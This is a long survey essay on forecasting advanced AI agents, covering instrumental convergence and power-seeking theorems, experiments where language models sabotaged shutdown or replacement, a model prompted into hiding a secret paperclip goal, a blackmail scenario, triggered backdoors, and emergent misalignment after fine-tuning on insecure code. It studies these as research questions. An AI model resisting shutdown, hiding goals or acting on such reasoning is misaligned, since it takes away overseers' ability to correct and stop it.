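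Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify that it had this goal, because nobody would otherwise trade with it. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if that part took up a lot of memory and almost never affected its choices.

### An example with four outcomes

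Suppose an agent's choices can lead to four final outcomes. Shutdown leads to A. If the agent stays on, it can bring about B, C or D, whichever it values most. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent random number between 0 and 1.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so there is a one in four chance that the best is A, the outcome of shutdown. In the other three cases, the agent has to stay on to get the best outcome. If staying on kept 99 outcomes open and shutdown still led to one, the agent would have to stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

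In the example, staying on is usually better only because the agent can then choose among more outcomes. Nothing makes the agent want to survive, and a quarter of the time it values A most.

The agent must be able to control what happens after it stays on. If B, C and D each occurred with a probability of one third whatever the agent did, the value of staying on would be the average of three random numbers. That average is as likely to be below the value of A as above it, so the agent would prefer to stay on only half the time.

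The bias towards staying on also requires that the agent lose little value by resisting shutdown. If resisting reduces the value it gets by 0.25, it should resist only when the best of B, C and D beats A by more than that. The probability of this is 3/4 − 0.25 + 0.25^4/4, or about 50 per cent. So a loss equal to a quarter of the range of values is enough to remove the bias.

### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

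Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. They describe the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward. The actions available in each state lead to other states with fixed probabilities. An optimal agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the highest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

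They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of an agent in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

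Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can move freely between two states, and stay in either, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The theorems don't require rewards to be random. There are 24 ways to assign any four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, to the four outcomes in the earlier example. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements like these when they say that something is true for "most" reward functions.

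One of their theorems concerns an agent choosing between two separate parts of its world. If the first part contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the second, entering the first is optimal for at least as many rearrangements as entering the second. Another result implies that an agent maximising its long-run average reward will usually avoid a shutdown state it cannot leave, provided it could remain permanently in at least two other states.

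Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. If the player dies at once, the game stays on a single "game over" screen, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the usual score.

The original theorems guarantee only that at least as many rearrangements of a reward function favour the side with more options as favour the other side. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens this result. It proves that in a small imaginary world where the agent could stay forever in any of four states, one of them shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of any reward function. It also suggests that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying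 immediately.

These results assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems rarely choose optimally in complicated environments. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. An agent that cared only about its next step would gain nothing from options further ahead. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more generally, but they have not proved this.

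They also did not prove that agents will take power from people. They conjecture that agents with a long enough view will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower other agents. As they use the term, an agent that wants to save whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them.

### What counting rearrangements leaves out

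Their result about shutdown also implies that a robot will usually not spend the rest of its existence in the exact centre of a room, because that is only one of many places it could stay.

Thorstad bases an objection on this feature. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If we take this at face value, developers have an easy way to stop agents resisting shutdown. But if a clever agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, they shouldn't be counted separately, and we can't infer much from shutdown counting as only one state.

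The second answer is surely right. As with Bertrand's chords, the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. But this doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which can be defended without counting states. The forest agent has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it can't look after trees from either. It has this reason because its goal is about the outside world and it can affect that world. The theorems don't assume that agents have such goals, so they leave out the main reason to expect real agents to resist shutdown.

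Thorstad also objects to giving every rearrangement equal weight. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 rearrangements of those values, he would prefer one of the crimes. But his upbringing didn't give him a rearrangement at random, so the count doesn't show that he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

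Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't pick reward functions at random either, since they usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems can't show how hard it is, because they don't describe how an agent acquires its goals.

Thorstad thinks even imperfect training would teach a superintelligence to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. As evidence that models understand such things, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and its answer was no. This is good evidence that the model could identify the acceptable answer, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do during a long task if nobody raised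 the question.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence under assumptions that seem favourable to it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He considers it fair to object that training an agent for a task would probably make it want to do that task, but he sets this objection aside for the sake of argument.

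In his model, a desire assigns a numerical value to every possible complete history of the world. He assumes that we expect the same average value for every history, that values above and below that average are equally likely, and that learning how much Sia values one history doesn't help us predict how much it values another. He then proves that for any two options whose expected consequences differ, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. The proof applies equally to options such as "seize the power station" and "dance the Macarena".

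Gallow finds that Sia can still be biased towards options that leave less to chance when there are three or more to choose from. Suppose Sia can choose a certain outcome or either of two gambles, each with an even chance of two further outcomes. If the values of outcomes follow a bell curve, the certain option is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each gamble about 32 per cent. A gamble's value is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less often very high or very low, and an option usually needs a very high value to beat two others.

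He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either change its desires, after which it will certainly choose prize a, or keep them and choose freely between prizes a and b. There are three possible histories: getting a with changed desires, getting a with the old ones, and getting b with the old ones. The first two count separately because Sia may prefer one to the other. Keeping its desires gives Sia access to two of the three histories, so the chance that it should keep them is two in three.

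The third bias is towards options that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the best of the five only one time in five, so Sia should turn it down the other four times. This is the four-outcome example in a different form, so on this point Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues.

But Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. In his example, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. A Sia that commits to a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. This is a valid counterexample to a universal claim, but a contrived one, because the safe option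 leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. In most situations, an agent that survives has more decisions ahead of it than one that doesn't.

Gallow therefore concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false, and that it does not show that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. He adds that an agent can be biased towards an act and still be very unlikely to perform it. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

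The most serious objection to Gallow's argument is that his models leave out actions that put an agent in a better position to act later, such as improving its technology or gathering resources. Suppose Sia can bring about any of 10 futures with its present tools, and any of 990 others if it first spends a day building better ones. If we pick one plan that starts with building tools and one that doesn't, Gallow proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either. But there is a 99% chance that the best of the 1,000 futures requires the better tools. To predict Sia's first move, we need to compare all the plans that begin with each move, and Gallow's result covers only pairs of plans.

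Gallow's framework can accommodate such actions, and his third bias then favours them. His first bias may work against them, because an agent often can't foresee what a new technology will lead to. In the tool example, Sia knows exactly what each tool will do, so only the third bias matters. For a real invention, we would have to estimate both biases.

Gallow's assumption that values are independent is also unrealistic. It means that we can't infer anything about how much Sia values one future from how much it values another, even if the two differ only in the position of one leaf. An agent that wanted paperclips would value those two futures equally, and it would value most futures by how many paperclips they contain. We can't say in general whether more realistic goals would make convergence stronger or weaker, because resources are very useful for some goals, such as making as many paperclips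 as possible, but not for others, such as keeping one particular paperclip clean.

### Living things maintain themselves

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) defends a position close to Pinker and LeCun's and gives an account of where drives come from. Unlike a river that dries up, a thirsty animal looks for more water. Heylighen attributes this difference to the fact that a living thing constantly rebuilds its own components and dies if it stops. Natural selection has therefore given it an inner drive to keep the process going, along with many mechanisms that steer it away from danger. Spitting out a bitter berry, for example, protects an animal from poison.

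A language model doesn't rebuild its own components. Data centre staff keep the electricity and cooling running, and Heylighen writes that if the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. People select models for being useful, which he thinks makes the models submissive and inclined to flatter. He traces the desire for dominance to competition over scarce resources, in which high-ranking animals eat first, and he sees nothing in AI training that would produce such a desire.

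This plausibly explains why animals value survival for its own sake and why language models need not. It also weakens the prediction that AI will seek rank or status, since an agent can collect resources without caring whether anyone looks up to it. Even a selfish agent like those in Hanson's economic models would trade if trading took fewer resources than fighting.

But Bostrom's argument does not require an inner drive. Heylighen accepts that a model can pursue goals its users give it, and can form further goals as means to those. A goal from a user can give the model a reason to avoid being shut down. If a user asks an AI agent to monitor a forest for a year, for example, a shutdown in the second month would prevent it from finishing.

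His claim that training couldn't produce a desire for power is also too hasty. Turner and colleagues mention that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps an agent to finish the game and to satisfy a reward for curiosity. Training can therefore favour a kind of survival in a system with no body to maintain. But the system might have learned only to avoid certain events on a screen, so we can't infer that it would resist an engineer trying to switch it off.

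### Does the frame problem undermine convergence?

Heylighen's separate argument against instrumental goals rests on the frame problem, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. No computer could evaluate all 30^60 (roughly 4 × 10^88) sequences facing a chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns, or all 10^2000 possible 500-word answers drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

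Heylighen concludes that an agent can't work out everything it does from a single final goal. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider people, hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and every way its precautions might interfere with one another. For example, it might replace wood with metal to keep out termites and then have to prevent rust. Animals and language models avoid this problem because they attend only to what seems relevant, and he argues that many values shape what seems relevant.

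This is a fair criticism of theorems about optimal agents, since nobody can build an agent that chooses optimally in the real world. But an agent doesn't have to be optimal to pursue a goal well. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining a tiny fraction of the 10^88 sequences. Likewise, instrumental convergence doesn't require an agent to remove every obstacle. The agent might deal with only a few obvious ones, such as an imminent shutdown.

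The frame problem gives an agent a reason to seek resources. People save money partly because they can't predict what they will need it for. If they could foresee every expense, they would know exactly how much to save. An agent that cannot plan for every hazard, from hurricanes to termites, has a similar reason to acquire things that would be useful in many emergencies.

Heylighen finally argues that language models choose each part of an answer because it is a plausible continuation, and that what counts as plausible for them reflects human values. If a user asked for a system to maximise paperclip production, he says, the probability that a model would suggest using human flesh is zero. Even if he is right about this example, many harmful steps are much less bizarre. He grants elsewhere that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence and use it to blackmail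 the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning training to refuse certain requests and actions. But guardrails would be unnecessary here if such steps were never plausible continuations. Staying switched on long enough to finish a job is more ordinary than blackmail and would seem sensible to most people.

### What convergent evolution can tell us

Another way to identify goals that any capable agent would have is to look for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait. Insects, birds and bats evolved flight separately, and so did octopuses and vertebrates with camera-like eyes. When distant lineages evolve the same trait, it is probably a good solution to a common problem rather than an accident of one species' history.

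Self-preservation is widespread among animals. Crows, octopuses and people all flee from danger, although their last common ancestor was a simple creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. But natural selection shaped all three lineages, so they are not independent evidence about minds in general.

For example, every animal capable of powered flight has wings and flaps them. Somebody who knew only about animals might conclude that flight requires both wings and flapping. Aeroplanes also have wings, because they need something to produce lift, but they don't flap them, because engineers could use propellers and jets instead.

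So we need to ask what problem a trait solves, and whether a built system would face it too. Turner and colleagues point out that neural networks trained to recognise images reliably learn to detect edges. Animal brains also detect edges, and in this case the resemblance does suggest something general about vision, because the networks did not evolve.

Self-preservation seems to have a general part and an evolved part. Any agent with unfinished work has a reason to keep existing, whether or not it evolved. Panic, pain and a desire to live even with nothing left to do seem more specific to evolved minds. Even in animals, selection has favoured survival only as far as it helped them leave descendants. Pacific salmon, for example, swim upstream to breed and then die.

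Resource acquisition is another trait on Bostrom's list. Animals gather food and defend territory, but this doesn't show that every agent will seek resources, because an animal needs food every day to stay alive and a program that answers one question does not. Animals are better compared with an agent that has a large, open-ended task, since more resources would let it do more of the task.

### Models that avoid shutdown or replacement

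These ideas can be tested on language models, which did not evolve. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, some models acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. This counts against Heylighen's picture of a system that would stop, but the behaviour has several possible explanations, which support different forecasts.

A model might resist shutdown for an instrumental reason, because it concludes that it can't complete its task if it shuts down. If so, it should interfere with shutdown less often when the task is finished or when its replacement will continue the same work. It should also resist a replacement with different goals more than one with the same goals. If it feared death instead, its behaviour would differ less between these cases.

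A model might instead be imitating the many human stories in which a machine resists being shut down. If so, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles such a story. It might resist even when it has no task to finish, and stop resisting if the experimenters described the same shutdown as routine maintenance.

The instructions might also be ambiguous. If somebody tells a model to solve ten problems and then warns it that the computer may shut down after the fifth, a reasonable interpretation is that the model should keep the computer running. Experimenters can check for this by stating that allowing the shutdown takes priority over solving the problems.

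Suppose a model interferes with the shutdown in 40 of 100 trials. If the number stays near 40 when a replacement will finish the problems, the instrumental explanation looks doubtful. If it drops to 2 when the model is told to put shutdown first, ambiguous instructions probably explain most of the original 40. The instrumental explanation could still be correct, though, because a model given that instruction has a different goal and so has less reason to resist.

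The explanations can also be true together. A model might have learned from stories that machines resist shutdown, and then use that idea when an instruction seems to require it. The reasons the model gives are not conclusive, since it could have learned them from the same stories. Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the situation at a time and checking whether the behaviour changes.

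Resistance to shutdown is a problem for engineers whatever its cause, but the cause matters more for predicting how other agents will behave. If models resist because they imitate human stories, an agent trained without human writing might not resist. But if they resist because shutdown would prevent them from achieving a goal, we should expect resistance from any capable agent with unfinished work, unless its goals include letting people stop it.

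## What agents trained on human records take from humans

Unlike Deep Blue, a language model starts out by learning to predict text that people wrote. It did not evolve, so it had no ancestors that survived because they felt hunger or fear, but a model that resists shutdown may be repeating something it learned from people. If so, humans are a better guide to its behaviour than we would expect from the argument about the space of possible minds.

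Bostrom's example of inheritance was a brain emulation, which engineers would make by copying a human brain. A language model learns only from what people have written, which gives an incomplete and distorted picture of them. People write more about quarrels than about uneventful days, and they also write about dragons, murderers and killer robots. A model could therefore pick up traits that are common in writing but rare in people.

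### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers first train a network to predict how documents continue, a stage called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this teaches the network more than common phrases. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, the network needs some method of multiplying. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself, it needs some representation of what each wants and knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use "persona" for any character that a network can simulate in this way, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems.

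Pre-training can preserve any pattern in human behaviour that helps to predict text, such as returning favours, holding grudges or misremembering famous quotations. Heylighen thinks that models absorb human values in this way. But a model has to predict everybody's writing, so it doesn't acquire one person's motives. It learns to continue both a nurse's advice and a fraudster's emails, and pre-training doesn't make it favour either.

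Developers then train the network to write one character's lines in dialogues between a user and an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, this mostly selects and refines a persona the network could already simulate. Their evidence includes a finding by Lu and colleagues that a pattern of internal activity tracks how assistant-like a model's current character is. The same pattern exists before this training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. So the training probably preserves much of how such people behave, while suppressing traits developers dislike, such as rudeness.

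Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the reward depends on whether the result works. This stage could weaken human habits the most, because a strange method that works gets the same reward as a familiar one. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. The self-taught chess network Leela played less like a person than Maia, which had learned from human games.

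A language model, however, starts this stage with human patterns already in place, and the rewards may mainly make some of them more frequent. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for and against this. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their pre-training text, but Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Both results concern abilities, and a model could learn new skills without changing its character.

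### Human-like behaviour in language models

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept one dollar out of ten, but people often turn down such offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that in several studies language models do too, unless the experimenters tell them to act as purely rational maximisers. How closely they match people depends on the model and on the wording of the instructions.

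Someone who expected language models to play the ultimatum game like humans would have made a better forecast than someone who expected them to act like Hanson's selfish economic agents. But a model gives up nothing by rejecting an offer, since it can't spend the money. Economists have also written about this game since 1982, so a model's training data may include many descriptions of how people play it. The model could reproduce the well-known result without any general concern for fairness. A game that nobody had written about would be a better test.

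Marks and colleagues give examples of humanlike behaviour that developers are unlikely to have rewarded. When someone asked Claude, Anthropic's assistant, why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's model o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. These statements are false and don't help the user, so the models probably picked them up from human writing.

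Models also express emotions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse at those times. Panic can impair human reasoning too, so the resemblance goes beyond the wording, although a difficult position in the game might have caused both the frightened words and the worse reasoning.

Some traits that agents inherit from human writing are not traits of humans. Marks and colleagues inserted the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal into the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4. The model gave making paperclips as the goal and added a reminder not to reveal it. Few people, if any, want to fill the world with paperclips, but writers have used the example for years to explain the danger of AI. To predict this answer, you would need to know what people write about machines rather than what people want.

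### Likeness in output and likeness in mechanism

The vending machine model wrote about wearing a blazer, as a human shopkeeper might, but it had no body. A model can produce the same output as a person by a different mechanism, which limits what we can infer from the output. If a friend crashes your car and apologises, you may expect them to drive more carefully next time, because the guilt that leads people to apologise also affects how they drive. If a model apologises after deleting your files, you can't infer that it will be more careful unless something similar links its apologies to its later actions.

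*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI model that predicts human behaviour and describes it as a foundation model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms by which people think. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that did not come from humans.

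This is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but a forecaster may not need a theory. Maia was useful for predicting human chess moves whether or not it reached them as a person would. The mechanism matters more when circumstances change. Two systems that behave alike in every familiar case can behave differently in a new one if their mechanisms differ, and nearly all forecasts about superintelligence concern new cases.

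Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about research that describes AI misbehaviour in human terms. They give the example of Schlatter and colleagues, who reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even after being instructed to allow shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task caused much of this behaviour. Gupta and colleagues would still allow human terms, but they want researchers who claim to have found a human-like motive to rule out simpler explanations first, such as role-play.

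Studying a model's internals only partly shows whether it works like a person. Marks and colleagues report that models use many of the same internal representations for the assistant as for characters in stories. For instance, when researchers activate a representation associated with sarcastic people in text, the assistant becomes sarcastic. This is evidence that the assistant works like other characters the network simulates. But a novelist can write a convincing murderer without having a murderer's brain, so it doesn't show that those characters work like people.

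### When people generalise from a model's answers

People judge one another's abilities by generalising. For example, someone who can do university physics can presumably do simple arithmetic, because they had to learn arithmetic first. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how well this works for language models.

Researchers showed people a question in an online survey and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the survey produced 18,972 examples. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed fairly regular patterns, so the researchers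 could train a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates.

They then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. For each question, the score was

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is people's confidence that it would, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. The researchers averaged these scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. A model does well if people trust it on the questions it gets right and doubt it on the ones it gets wrong.

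GPT-4 scored highest of the models, at 0.569, when α was 1, the setting for a user who relies on a model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, when α was 99, the setting for a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are serious, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

Their ranking is weak evidence for this, because the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions. The poor scores of all eight models are more striking. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would have been roughly 60 per cent confident, on average, in answers that turned out to be wrong.

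Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but failed at a nearly identical one. In people, these abilities have common causes, such as schooling, so one is good evidence of another. A language model can have one without the other, so someone who judges it as they would a person will trust it on tasks where it fails.

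The eight models are now old, and better models make fewer such mistakes, but they still make some odd ones. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise write in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems can solve expert-level problems but still fail in unintuitive ways.

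Marks and colleagues argue that such mistakes are compatible with their account. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better. Similarly, a network may be simulating a competent assistant badly. This may well be true, but it makes the account hard to test, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour while strange behaviour can be put down to a flawed simulation. It would be easier to test if it came with forecasts, for example that strange mistakes will become rarer as networks improve while human-like emotions and habits persist. Even if the account is right, a user deciding whether to trust the network still needs to predict its mistakes.

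### Bad code and bad character

People also generalise about character. We would hesitate to lend money to someone who cheats his customers, even if he has never cheated a friend. In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues discovered by accident that a language model's bad conduct can similarly spread from one area to another.

Researchers fine-tuned several models, meaning they trained existing models further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for help with computer code with code that contained a security flaw, and none mentioned the flaw. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the models then praised the Nazis and suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom, although the examples were about programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

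According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code requested for educational purposes. They also trained models on examples that contained insecure code only when the user's text included a trigger. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* explains that these models behaved badly only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested them without knowing it would have noticed nothing wrong.

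Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, particularly the remarks about Hitler and the hostility to humans. Nobody had asked them for a forecast, so this isn't quite a failed prediction, but they are unlikely to have given that rating if they had expected the results. They all knew the human idea of a bad character, and it apparently had not led them to expect this.

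Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it isn't limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects, and each set made it misbehave more broadly. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

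Reinforcement learning had the same effect on another OpenAI model, o3-mini. The researchers gave the model a higher score when its own answers were wrong, without showing it any bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, each of which responds to a certain kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training and found the ten that most strongly controlled misbehaviour. The strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned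 models misbehave less. Some misaligned versions of o3-mini also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues traced similar features in four other models to the kind of text that might have produced them. They searched a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Activating a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

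### Does character explain it?

Marks and colleagues think training a model on an answer makes its assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer. Somebody who slips security flaws into a stranger's code may be malicious, and a malicious person is more likely than most to admire Hitler. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code. Models trained on these requests, with nearly the same code as before, did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns to act rather than to bully.

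But the result might also occur because the model learned to give bad answers only when asked for them, just as Betley's models learned to misbehave only after a trigger. Its answers to other requests would then stay the same, whatever the examples implied about anyone's character.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before the bad training, they recorded six models' internal activity on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far the activity on each test prompt was from the average for the training examples. After the training, the closer prompts drew more evil answers. Over 12 combinations of models and training data, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What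 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could use a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave afterwards.

A thoroughly evil character should be evil on any topic. Li and colleagues found that models prompted to play such a character behaved roughly this way, since distance then made no difference. They also changed the format of training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This cut misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same and a person's character doesn't improve when they put dangerous advice in code.

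These results count strongly against the idea that the training simply replaces the assistant with a villain. They are less of a problem for a milder version of the account, in which the training makes a villain more likely in some circumstances than in others. Humans are inconsistent too, and someone who cheats at work may be honest at home. We can use distance to predict that training on medical advice is likely to affect answers about money, but distance doesn't explain why the model would suggest a robbery instead of giving a merely confused answer. The features that Wang and colleagues found at least partly explain this.

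*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports tests of three models, trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Each model gave eight answers to each of 168 prompts on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent for the medical model, 34.5 per cent for the financial model and 27.3 per cent for the sports model. Most answers were not misaligned, so someone who predicted that such a model would behave badly in any given conversation would usually have been wrong.

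Gupta and colleagues rescored a single set of answers and got misalignment rates between 3.7 and 12.9 per cent, depending on which AI model judged them and where the threshold was set. They also fine-tuned a small model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, and 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers were still judged misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind, regardless of what that training implies about character.

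It is also uncertain how quickly models recover. Wang and colleagues found that little more than a hundred examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly fast recovery was largely a side effect of the length of the example answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

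For now, the idea of character is useful mainly for spotting risks. A developer who considers what an example implies about its author will notice risks that are easy to miss when looking only at the subject matter. But developers can't use the idea to predict how often a model will misbehave or on which topics. Measurements of the model's internal activity have done better at predicting the topics.

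### Does the likeness fade?

If models resemble people because they learned from human text, the resemblance might weaken as developers put more effort into later stages of training. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* recounts a 2023 finding by Chen and colleagues that successive GPT models made more rational economic choices by textbook standards. People often fall short of those standards, so this might mean that better models are less like us, but it might equally mean that they have become more like people who have studied economics.

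Marks and colleagues say that developers greatly expanded this later training during 2025, and that the persona account did not seem to become a weaker guide to assistants' behaviour. This is the impression of three people who work closely with such systems, not a measurement. They find it plausible that the account will stay as useful as it is now or become much less useful.

One experiment suggests that later training changes how a model writes the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to decide whether to set a simple probability problem (heads) or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. In 50 variations of the experiment, it tended to favour whichever result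 led to the task it preferred, whereas before the later training the underlying network gave each result a probability of about one half.

A system that only predicted text would have no reason to give higher odds to coin-toss results that favour the assistant. The assistant's preferences may have affected the other text the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Someone who understood the assistant's character could still predict a lot in the first case, but might miss something important in the second.

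Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users talking. The network might learn to switch between characters until it found one that kept a particular user talking. Every character might be sincere, and none would be trying to prolong the conversation, so a forecaster who studied only their motives would not see what the system was doing.

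The text that models learn from now also includes a great deal about earlier chatbots. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Future models may therefore behave like earlier models and like people's descriptions of them. If so, forecasters would learn more from studying the last generation of assistants than from studying people.

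AIs seem least likely to behave like people on tasks where people have left little to imitate. Marks and colleagues mention training AIs to interpret industrial sensors or genomic data, or to operate machinery directly in hundreds of scattered factories. A model might still talk about such work like a helpful engineer, because it has read what engineers write. But human behaviour is of little use in predicting how it would run hundreds of factories at once, since no person has done that.

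## How far designers' intentions predict what an agent does

A company that trains an AI to run hundreds of factories can't learn much from watching people, but it does know what it wants the AI to do. We predict ordinary machines from their makers' intentions all the time. Hardly anyone knows how a dishwasher works, but we expect it to wash dishes because somebody designed it to. This is what Bostrom called predictability through design competence. For an agent, the inference has four premises:

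- The designers have a definite goal for the agent.
- Their method of building the agent gives it that goal.
- The agent keeps the goal.
- Acting on the goal looks the way the designers pictured it.

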